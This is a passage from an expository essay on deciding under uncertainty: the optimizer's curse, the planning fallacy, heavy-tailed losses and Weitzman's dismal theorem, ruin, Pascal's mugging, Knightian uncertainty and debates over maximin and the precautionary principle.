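Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what was already known about such options. Suppose designs of this kind average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Design A is estimated at 70, with a standard error of 5, and design B at 80, with a standard error of 20. The company should keep 10²/(10² + 5²) = 80 per cent of A's lead over the average and 10²/(10² + 20²) = 20 per cent of B's. The corrected estimates are 66 for A and 56 for B, so A is the better choice. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". The method requires knowing how good such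 designs usually are, and Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge would come from. The obvious source is a record of how earlier designs turned out.

Garrabrant (2018) argues in *Optimization Amplifies* that someone who searches through enough options will find outcomes that would hardly ever arise by chance. For example, a number drawn at random from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly does.

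A tiny error in the goal can also change the result completely. Suppose someone wants the number furthest from 0.499 among numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, but mistakenly looks for the one furthest from 0.501. The end furthest from 0.499 is 1, while the end furthest from 0.501 is 0. With only ten numbers, the result could be near either end whichever goal is used. With a million, it will almost certainly be near 1 for the intended goal and near 0 for the mistaken one. Garrabrant concludes that people designing powerful AI need a mathematician's precision, because a search that strong can magnify a small mistake.

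This is a good reason to distrust high scores, but the top-scoring option can still be a good one. If the true values of 100 options vary as much as the errors in their scores, and both follow bell curves, the top score will exceed the average by about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the true values. About half of that lead will be real, so the option is still much better than one picked at random. The result is much worse if the errors can be enormous and the true values cannot, because the top score is then almost all error.

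### Plans that run late

People are often too optimistic even when they have only one plan to assess. The *planning fallacy* is the habit of believing that a project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 university students when they would hand in their theses, and when they would do so if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

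| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. The week's gap between the worst-case forecast and this average was small enough to be due to chance. It matters more that only about half the students finished by their worst-case date, which they should almost never have missed. Assuming the worst made the forecasts less biased but no more accurate, with a typical error of about 23 days for both the worst-case forecast and the best guess.

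Listing everything that could go wrong may not help either. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, Jørgensen (2010) ran three experiments in which software developers listed either a few risks or as many as they could, and then estimated how long a job would take. Those who made longer lists gave lower median estimates each time: 150 hours against 160, 80 against 120, and 200 against 316. Four companies that had done the third job took a median of about 700 hours. In a fourth experiment, project managers who listed more risks to a conference thought the conference was more likely to succeed.

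Taken one at a time, most of these differences could be due to chance. Pooling Jørgensen's significance tests by a standard method gives reasonable evidence that longer lists raised confidence (*p* ≈ 0.02) and weaker evidence that they lowered the estimates (*p* ≈ 0.06). Longer lists may have these effects because people list the worst risks first and then judge the whole project by the minor ones they thought of last. The developers also worked quickly on simple jobs, where they learned little from a longer list. Jørgensen still recommends listing risks, but only after estimating the work without them. The planner then adds the expected delay from each risk, plus an allowance for risks nobody has thought of, so a longer list can only raise the estimate.

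In *Imagining Threats*, Schneier suggests that people instead overestimate the risk of terrorism, because the last threats they think of are the most outlandish and frightening, and they feel little control over them. Schneier offers no experiment to support this, but the suggestion is a reason not to assume that people underestimate every kind of risk.

### Assuming the worst or checking the record

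The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the present one. Suppose a builder estimates that a job will take 100 days. The builder's last ten jobs took 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2 and 3 times as long as estimated. The average is 1.5, so the builder should expect 150 days. A client who needs a date the builder will meet nine times in ten should plan on 200 days. If the client planned on the worst case, 300 days, the finished building would be empty for at least 100 days nine times in ten.

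The builder can work out from the record how large a correction to make, which isn't possible from the advice to assume the worst. The record also lets the builder estimate how long the job will take separately from how much lateness the client can tolerate.

But predictions based on a past record can also be wrong. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. They remembered finishing similar work about a day before the deadline. On average, they finished this assignment about three days early when they had one week and five days early when they had two, so predictions based only on their memories would have been too pessimistic. Students who first described how the assignment could follow their usual pattern made predictions that were right on average, though individual predictions were off by as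 much as before.

Someone planning a new kind of project may have no similar projects to consult, and may have to estimate a finish date by imagining the worst case. The thesis students' forecasts suggest that the chance of finishing by that date is roughly even, so it makes sense to allow more time if being late would cause serious problems.

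## When rare losses dominate the total

In one year, a fire insurer may pay for a thousand burnt kitchens and one burnt warehouse, with the warehouse costing more than all the kitchens combined. The insurer then has good reason to study warehouses, even if it weights every loss by its probability and adds no pessimism. Losses like these have a *heavy tail*, meaning extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total or the average.

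*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) contrasts people's weight with their wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Leaving the heaviest person out of a sample of a thousand therefore barely changes the average weight, while leaving out the richest can badly distort an estimate of average wealth.

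### The worst 1 per cent

The standard model of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*. Every loss is at least some minimum *m*, and the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The number *a* is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Losses above 2,000 are a quarter as common as losses above 1,000 if *a* is 2, and half as common if *a* is 1.

When *a* is above 1, the average loss is *ma*/(*a* − 1). The worst fraction *p* of losses starts at *mp*^(−1/*a*), and the average of those losses is *a*/(*a* − 1) times that figure. Multiplying their average by *p* and dividing by the overall average gives their share of the total:

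*p*^(1 − 1/*a*).

| Tail exponent *a* | Share of the total from the worst 1% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 66% |

By comparison, the tallest 1 per cent of adults supply little more than 1 per cent of total height.

Suppose an insurer's claims follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1,000 and an exponent of 1.1. The average claim is 11,000, though half of all claims are below 1,900. The worst 1 per cent start at about 66,000 and average about 724,000. If the insurer left these out of its calculations, it would charge about 3,800 per claim, roughly a third of what it needs.

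The tail also affects which precautions are worth buying. Out of every 10,000 fires, one safety measure prevents half of the 9,900 that are not in the worst 1 per cent, and another prevents a third of the 100 that are. The first stops 4,950 fires and saves 17 per cent of the total cost, while the second stops about 33 and saves 22 per cent.

The worst loss is still unlikely. An insurer that set aside a million for every claim would hold about 90 times too much, because only one claim in 2,000 is that large. But the calculation does justify working to find out how often the largest fires occur, how large they get and what would stop them. People often skip this work, and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives their failure to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses as one basis for precaution.

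When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. At exactly 1, losses between 10,000 and 100,000 add as much to the average as losses between 1,000 and 10,000, and so does every further tenfold range, so the sum grows without limit. Insurers cap what they pay. With *a* at 1 and a minimum loss of 1,000, the average payment is about 7,900 if the cap is a million and about 14,800 if it is a billion. The higher cap nearly doubles the price of the insurance, even though only one claim in a million would reach it.

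### Estimating the tail from past losses

An insurer has to estimate the exponent from a record that may not include the largest losses. With an exponent of 1.1, a record of 100 claims has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the worst 1 per cent. The average claim in a record that misses them will usually be nearer 3,800 than the true average of 11,000.

Financial regulators often base stress tests for banks on the worst event in the record. Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2018), in *Challenges in Implementing Worst-Case Analysis*, examined how well this works. They define the worst case over *n* days as the loss that any one day has a 1 in *n* chance of exceeding. Ten years of trading is about 2,500 days, so the worst case over that period is the 1-in-2,500 loss. An analyst can estimate it by taking the largest loss in the record, or by fitting a Pareto curve to the few largest losses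 and reading the 1-in-2,500 loss off it.

On average, the worst historical loss exceeds the true figure by a proportion Γ(1 − 1/*a*) − 1, where *a* is the exponent and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The excess is 77 per cent when *a* is 2, 35 per cent when it is 3 and 16 per cent when it is 5. A regulator who relies on the worst historical loss may therefore make banks hold more capital than they need.

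However, the average hides how often a record understates the risk. A few records contain an enormous loss that pulls the average up, but 37 per cent contain no loss as large as the true 1-in-2,500 figure. Even if conditions stay the same, a bank that treats the worst daily loss of the last ten years as a ceiling has an even chance of seeing a larger one in the next ten.

The fitted curve uses more of the data, so its estimates vary less from record to record. It is also less biased for the heaviest tails, but the historical worst does better for lighter ones. Danielsson and colleagues find that, in theory, the switch comes at an exponent of about 5 or 6 for one common family of distributions. They then compared the two methods on 888 US stocks between 1995 and 2011. For stocks with exponents between 2 and 3, the fitted worst daily loss was on average 0.9 percentage points smaller than the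 historical one. For exponents between 4 and 5, it was 1.2 points larger, and the two crossed at about 3. The estimates therefore diverge roughly as the theory predicts, but nobody can tell from this comparison which is closer to the truth, because a stock's true worst case is unknown.

They advise against fitting one curve to the whole record, because ordinary days would dominate the fit. The curve could match those days well and still be badly wrong about the extremes.

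### The dismal theorem

In climate change, the middle of the distribution is a poor guide to the tail. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) set a Pareto distribution and a bell curve to give the same 50 per cent chance of sensitivity exceeding 3°C and the same 15 per cent chance of it exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 6°C is then 6 per cent under the Pareto distribution and 2 per cent under the bell curve. For 10°C, the chances are 1.4 per cent and 7 in 10 million.

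The choice of curve can therefore determine the expected loss from climate change. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes half or more of the expected loss of welfare to the tail. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls outcomes with a probability of 5 per cent or less "extremely unlikely", but Quiggin points out that this description also covers most risks people insure against, such as car crashes.

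The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, had already given a general reason, his *dismal theorem*, to expect heavy tails. The theorem concerns how much people today would give up to provide one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The poorer future people turn out to be, the more the extra unit is worth to them. If their consumption is *C*, with today's level set at 1, the unit is worth *C*^(−η), where η measures their aversion to risk. Weitzman took 2 as a plausible value of η, at which an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved.

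Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the average value of the extra unit is then exp(η²*s*²/2). With η at 2, it rises very fast:

| Spread *s* | Average value of the extra unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 66 million |
| 4 | 79 trillion |

The answer is finite if people know the spread, but they have to estimate it from limited evidence, so they must average over all the values it might have. After *n* observations, the probability of a large spread *s* falls roughly as 1/*s*^(*n* + *k*), where *k* depends on what people believed beforehand. A one-in-a-million chance that the spread is 3 adds 66 to the average, and a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is 4 adds another 79. More observations make large spreads less likely, but an exponential of *s*²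 eventually outgrows any power of *s*, so the average is infinite however much data people have. Mixing bell curves of different widths has produced a heavy-tailed curve, although none of them has a heavy tail itself. With η above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite.

Weitzman did not think any society would pay an infinite price, so he set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. That minimum depends on λ, which measures how much people would pay to avoid that end. If λ is 100, they would give up about a tenth of their consumption to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of it. The theorem is that the value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ grows.

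In an example from the paper, if a catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 per cent and λ is 1,000, society should pay up to 83 per cent of its consumption to prevent it. That share depends heavily on λ, falling to 33 per cent if λ is 100 and rising to 98 per cent if it is 10,000. The λ of 100 comes from studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, and nobody has a comparable measurement for the end of civilisation.

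### Where the infinity comes from

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), sets out those conditions. One is that the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such values would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption, however small the chance of a collision, but real societies tolerate tiny risks when preventing them is ruinously expensive.

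The tail must also be heavy enough. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its present level is proportional to *c*^*K*, the average value of an extra unit is infinite only if η is at least *K*. Nordhaus estimated *K* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. War or turmoil in commodity prices caused most of the largest falls. For disasters in general, *K* was about 4.2, well above the usual estimates of η. (Nordhaus puts the threshold for η one higher than *K*, but he applies a formula for probability densities to an exponent for cumulative probabilities.) For falls of more than 70 per cent, however, *K* was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and some of those observations came from a single country, Liberia. If η is 2, this estimate gives only modest reassurance that the average is finite. National data may also understate the risk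 to the whole planet, because a ruined country can get help from its neighbours.

Nordhaus also argued that ice cores covering 400,000 years rule out a climate sensitivity much above 12°C, and that such a limit removes the infinity. But the harm from each degree is also uncertain. In the damage formula of a leading economic model, 10°C of warming costs 19 per cent of output. Weitzman calculated that, after two centuries of 2 per cent annual growth, this loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Even a heavy tail of temperatures hardly matters if damages are that mild, but warming below the limit could still be catastrophic if damages rise much more steeply.

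Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that any of several bounds would remove the infinity. He objected that the answer then depends on the bound, which the analyst has to choose with little evidence, much as the insurer's price depended on its cap. Some critics, including Nordhaus, hoped people could wait, learn how bad the warming would be and correct course. Weitzman doubted there would be time, since about 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there a century later.

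A limit on losses can also reverse the usual conclusion that heavy tails justify more spending. At a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million, Weitzman's heavy-tailed Pareto curve gives a 25 per cent chance of at least 5°C of warming, and the thin-tailed bell curve gives 29 per cent. If warming beyond 5°C did no further damage, the bell curve would justify more spending.

Nordhaus suggests a practical check. A city that plans for the worst earthquake in a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. It can then repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 and so on. If the distance levels off, ordinary cost–benefit analysis works, though the tail may still have a large effect on the result. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 and 1,000, the analysis gives no answer until someone sets a limit on the harm. The check also shows that the tail is irrelevant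 to the choice when no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, because they add the same loss to every option.

Neither economist expected the worst to happen. Weitzman wrote that the most catastrophic outcomes would probably never occur. He compared them to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which people were right to worry about even though it did not happen.

### Losses that end the game

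Taleb and colleagues think some losses should not enter an average at all, because nobody can recover from them. Suppose a gambler has a 90 per cent chance of doubling a stake and a 10 per cent chance of losing it. The average payout is 1.8 times the stake. If 100 gamblers play once each, about 90 of them double their money and the group comes out well ahead. If one gambler tries to play 100 times and stakes everything each time, the first loss leaves nothing to bet with, so the chance of having any money left at the end is about 1 in 38,000.

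For a society, *ruin* in this sense means irreversible destruction, such as human extinction. A risk of one in 10,000 may look acceptable, but a society that takes 10,000 such risks has a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and one that keeps taking them forever is certain to be ruined. Past experience gives little warning, because any society able to look back on it has not been ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They also argue that ruin lasts forever and so does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They apply this only to harm that could spread through a whole system and could not be undone. They exclude crossing the road and small-scale nuclear power, but include genetically modified crops because these can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

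The arithmetic holds for risks that continue at the same level. If people take a one-in-10,000 risk once, their total risk is one in 10,000, and if each later risk is half the one before, the total never reaches one in 5,000.

Nor does ruin need an infinite cost to count heavily. Suppose a society gains 1 unit of benefit a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending each year. It can expect to last 1,000 years and gain 1,000 units. A new technology would raise the yearly benefit to 1.1 units. If it also raised the yearly risk to 1 in 900, the expected total would fall to 990, and the society should refuse it. If the risk rose only to 1 in 950, the total would rise to 1,045, and the society should accept. An ordinary average can deal with ruin if it includes the whole lost future. (Nobody knows such risks this precisely, which may be a separate reason for caution.)

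An infinite loss also makes it impossible to compare two dangers. Suppose an asteroid has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity, and a mission to deflect it would work except for a one-in-a-million chance of steering it into the Earth. Launching the mission and doing nothing both have an infinite expected loss, even though launching makes extinction far less likely. This problem also arises in practice. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate change compares with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and admitted he had no full answer.

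Taleb and colleagues recognise that a precaution can create new risks to the whole system, so they prefer stopping a dangerous activity to adding a countermeasure. This is sensible when people are causing the danger, but it doesn't help against a natural threat such as an asteroid. To the objection that banning genetically modified crops could cause famine, they reply that hunger comes from bad policy, and that the maize the United States turns into ethanol could feed hundreds of millions of people. They may be right, but this is an argument about how likely famine would be without the crops, and treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

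The danger from the crops themselves is also disputed. Weitzman thought it far smaller than the danger from climate change, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and plants bred for farmers' purposes should compete badly in the wild. Taleb and colleagues disagree. They argue that natural mutations start in one place and usually die out there, while farmers can plant an engineered variety across the world before anyone discovers its faults. Both sides worry about heavy-tailed risks, but only evidence about how engineered genes spread can show whether these crops pose one.

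### Pascal's mugging

Anyone who gives enough weight to vast losses becomes easy to exploit. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands a small sum and threatens to cause immense harm by unheard-of means if the victim refuses. Suppose the victim puts the chance that the threat is real at one in a trillion. If the stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people, the expected death toll from refusing is 1,000, so a victim who minimises expected deaths will pay. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can threaten to kill more people.

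The stranger succeeds if the victim's belief in the threats falls more slowly than the threatened harm grows. The dismal theorem depends on the same comparison between how fast probability falls and how fast loss grows. If the victim thinks each tenfold increase in the threat makes it a hundred times less likely to be true, the expected loss shrinks as the threat grows, and exaggerating no longer helps the stranger. Such steep doubt is reasonable, because anyone can easily name a larger number. But the victim has to maintain it for every number the stranger could name, including numbers so large that no evidence could settle how likely the threat is.

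Another defence is to limit the loss assigned to any outcome. Suppose the limit is the loss of humanity, counted as 8 billion lives at $10 million each, or $80 quadrillion. The $10 trillion asteroid mission is then worth its cost only if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 8,000. If including future generations makes the limit a thousand times larger, the threshold drops to 1 in 8 million. With either limit, the stranger eventually gains nothing by naming a larger number. But a victim who puts the threat at one in a trillion would still hand over a small sum, because the expected loss from refusing could be as high as $80,000 even under the lower limit. A person who adopts a limit must accept that harm beyond it makes no difference.

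Some people would ignore any probability below a certain level. Weitzman considered such cutoffs arbitrary, and they also fail when small risks recur. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 will accept a one-in-a-million risk of ruin every day, which adds up to about 3.6 per cent over a century. Applying the cutoff to the whole century avoids this, but then whether a risk is ignored depends on which other risks are grouped with it.

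Taleb and colleagues discuss a milder version of the problem, the complaint that their rule would require precautions against the Loch Ness monster. They answer that the monster, if it existed, could harm only people at Loch Ness. That answer fails against the mugger, who can threaten the whole world. Their condition that the risk be genuine is a better answer, provided it means that someone can point to a way the harm could happen. This would exclude the mugger, who can offer only a number, but not an insurer who can point to warehouses that have burned down, or a climate scientist who can point to methane that warming could release from frozen soils.

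## When the probabilities are unknown

An insurer can use past fires to estimate how often warehouses burn down. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new technology has no such record, and may be able to describe a disaster but have no idea how likely it is.

Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. It is named after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) separates a pure form, in which people know nothing about the probabilities, from a bounded form, in which they know only a range, such as 10 to 20 per cent. A range of 1.99 to 2 per cent is practically a known risk, while a range of 1 to 99 per cent is close to pure uncertainty.

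Some of these decisions are easy. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The decision is difficult when some possible outcomes are net gains and others are net losses, as with a technology that is worth $900 million but might do enormous harm.

One old approach is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The resulting probabilities also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who lists "flood" and "no flood" gives a flood a probability of 1/2, but listing "mild flood", "severe flood" and "no flood" raises it to 2/3.

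### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example of how people react to unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
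| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But then there are more than 30 yellow ones, so "red or yellow" wins on more than 60 balls and "black or yellow" on only 60.

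This pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*, which means deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. People act as if there were few black balls when they turn down the bet on black, and as if there were few yellow ones when they turn down "red or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this behaviour into a rule. The decision-maker starts with a set *C* of probability distributions and values each act *f* at

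min E_*P*[*u*(*f*)], taken over every distribution *P* in *C*,

where *u* is utility and E_*P* is the average under *P*. The decision-maker then chooses the act with the highest value. The flood council followed the same rule, with losses in place of utilities, when it minimised its highest expected loss over a range of probabilities.

Suppose *C* contains every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, and winning $100 has a utility of 100. The four bets are then worth 33, 0, 33 and 67, so the rule yields both of the popular choices. If the person knows that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, the values are 33, 22, 56 and 67, and the choices are the same. If *C* contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

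At the other extreme, *C* could contain every distribution over the three colours, including those with no red balls and those with only red balls. All four bets are then worth 0. Plain maximin gives the same answer, because any of the bets might win nothing. As Stewart (2024) notes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the two rules coincide when the set excludes no distribution. Plain maximin therefore ignores even the person's knowledge that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

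Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people follow their rule exactly when their preferences meet certain conditions. One condition, *certainty-independence*, is that someone who prefers one act to another still does after combining each, in the same proportions, with the same sure outcome. Another, *uncertainty aversion*, is that someone who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, when every mix of black and yellow balls is considered possible, a bet on either colour is worth 0. But tossing a coin to choose the colour gives exactly a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the combination is worth 33.

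The coin example also shows a weakness in the rule. If the coin lands before anyone draws a ball, the person is left with an ordinary bet on one colour, which the rule again values at 0. Someone who would have paid $30 for the combination would then sell the remaining bet for almost nothing, just because they learned how the coin landed.

The theorem also does not specify which distributions belong in the set. A wide set may reflect poor evidence or a cautious temperament. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the rule with a stricter test. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if the chosen act does at least as well as the alternative under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if the act's minimum expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's. Choosing "black or yellow" over red passes the stricter test because it wins on 60 balls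 instead of 30. Choosing red over black passes only the weaker test because black is the better bet if there are more than 30 black balls.

### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of plain maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should look to the worst place they might get. Rawls agreed that maximin is unsuitable for most decisions and gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

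- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

Together, the conditions mean that people who take the gamble would gain little that they want, might end up with an outcome they could not bear, and have no probabilities from which to conclude that the danger is too remote to matter.

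In *A core precautionary principle*, Gardiner (2006) used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before the harm is proven. In one of Gardiner's examples, option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely these outcomes are should choose B. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the threat be realistic.

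Gardiner's case for acting on climate change has a premise for each of Rawls's conditions:

- The climate is so complex that nobody has reliable probabilities for the size, distribution and timing of the damage.
- The world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions, so people would lose little by doing so.
- The damage may be catastrophic.

The conclusion is that governments should cut emissions without waiting for better probabilities. Weitzman's calculations challenge the first premise because they assign probabilities to different amounts of warming, but those probabilities varied enormously with the choice of curve. The second premise is weaker. Gardiner accepts that the costs are large in absolute terms but calls them manageable, especially compared with the possible damage. Rawls's condition is stricter because it requires that people hardly care about what they give up.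 Many people would care about higher energy prices, even if they thought them worth paying.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues for caution about the climate in another way, by giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, doubts that any one rule can capture precaution, because navigators take different precautions at different stages of dealing with a problem.

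### A job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and having two job offers. One job is in New York and is tedious and badly paid. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and the new employee would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. Someone who follows maximin must stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a road to get a better lunch. (People also die in New York, of course. If the decision-maker includes that possibility, the two jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin no longer favours either.)

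This is a good objection to using maximin for every decision, but Rawls did not propose that. The example does not meet his conditions, because airlines' safety records make the probability of a crash known, and anyone tempted by the Chicago job cares about what it offers. A fairer test would involve an experimental aircraft with no safety record and a job that is only slightly better. Staying in New York then seems sensible. If the aircraft is experimental but the job is far better, Rawls's conditions again are not met, and they do not include a rule for what the traveller should do instead.

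### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the weakest.

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay. The rule is controversial only when precautions require large sacrifices, and in those cases Rawls's second condition fails. Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Removing every worst case that a pandemic might bring could mean keeping people at home indefinitely, and removing those of artificial intelligence would mean losing large gains in health and wealth. Applying maximin to such cases means dropping Rawls's second condition and defending the rule despite these losses, a position Sunstein thinks is far from obvious. The restricted rule still has some use, because governments sometimes put off even cheap precautions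 on the grounds that the danger is unproven.

**Maximin requires infinite risk aversion.** Several economists objected that people would choose maximin only if they would refuse any gain, however large, to avoid the slightest worsening of the worst outcome. Suppose one option has a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of a terrible outcome. Another has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second option, which seems mad.

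Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong about pure Knightian uncertainty, because the example depends on stated probabilities. The objection can succeed when the uncertainty is bounded. If the chance of a terrible outcome is known to be between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, plain maximin still treats that outcome as decisive. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this problem because it gives the outcome a probability of at most 0.05 per cent, so a loss of 10,000 adds no more than 5 to the expected loss.

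Sunstein rejects the objection that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Sunstein agrees that an observer can often infer probabilities from people's choices, but denies that this makes the probabilities well founded. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers.

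Ellsberg's urn is a stronger reply, because no probabilities fit the choices most people make when betting on it. Savage's followers can answer that those people are making a mistake and should settle on one estimate. The disagreement is therefore about whether people should decide by a single estimate when the evidence does not supply one.

**Pure uncertainty is rare.** Regulators usually have data on similar hazards, or can at least say that a risk is between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent. Sunstein mostly accepts this objection, the strongest of the four, but thinks there are exceptions, such as new technologies and the early stages of a pandemic. If he is right, plain maximin will seldom apply, and it will usually be more useful to ask how wide a range of probabilities the evidence leaves open.

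Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. If both options do well in the same state and badly in the other, the first has the higher expected value only if the bad state has a probability above 5/6. Choosing the first still makes sense if the figures are in money and a loss of 6 would mean bankruptcy. But a regulator who has no probabilities could reasonably allow a technology that might bring $2 billion a year and might lose $10 million. Both judgements require a sense of how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

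The drawback of maximin is clearer when the budget is limited. Suppose a country faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser hazards, some of them 90 per cent likely. Under maximin, the country would deal with the catastrophes first. Paying to remove one of them might leave no money for the likely hazards.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution is not too burdensome. These conditions are roughly Rawls's, but looser. In harder cases, Sunstein thinks no simple rule is adequate, though strong protection against a possible catastrophe is reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

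### When the precaution could also be disastrous

A precaution may have an unknown worst case of its own. If a government bans a new biological technique for fear of an accident, it might lose the vaccine that would have stopped a later pandemic. Suppose either catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, and the ban also loses 5 in benefits. The largest loss is 1,000 if the government allows the technique and 1,005 if it bans it. A government that follows maximin therefore allows it, even if the technique is far more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one.

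Even rough ranges help the government choose. If the chance of catastrophe is 0 to 5 per cent with the technique and 0 to 1 per cent without it, the highest expected loss is 50 if the technique is allowed and 10 + 5 = 15 if it is banned, so the government should ban it. If the range is 0 to 5 per cent in both cases, the highest expected losses are 50 and 55, so the government should allow it.

Critics of the precautionary principle point out that people can always imagine a precaution ending in disaster. Gardiner sensibly answers that threats must be realistic, but Sunstein observes that dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. The requirement also doesn't help when the original threat and the danger from the precaution are both credible. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the core principle, but Sunstein, like the critics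 of Taleb and colleagues, worries that restricting them could leave poor people short of food.

### Is the precautionary principle incoherent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent, because precise versions of it conflict with other reasonable principles of choice. He proved this for two versions, which Stewart restates and extends.

Under one version of the principle, people should prefer whichever act is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose two designs for a dam each have a 3 per cent chance of a fatal collapse. With the first design, there is a 2 per cent chance that 1,000 people will die and a 1 per cent chance that 10,000 will. With the second, these chances are reversed. The first design is clearly better because it makes the worse disaster less likely, but this version requires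 indifference. Someone who favours precaution can avoid this contradiction by dropping the demand for indifference, and has little reason to keep it.

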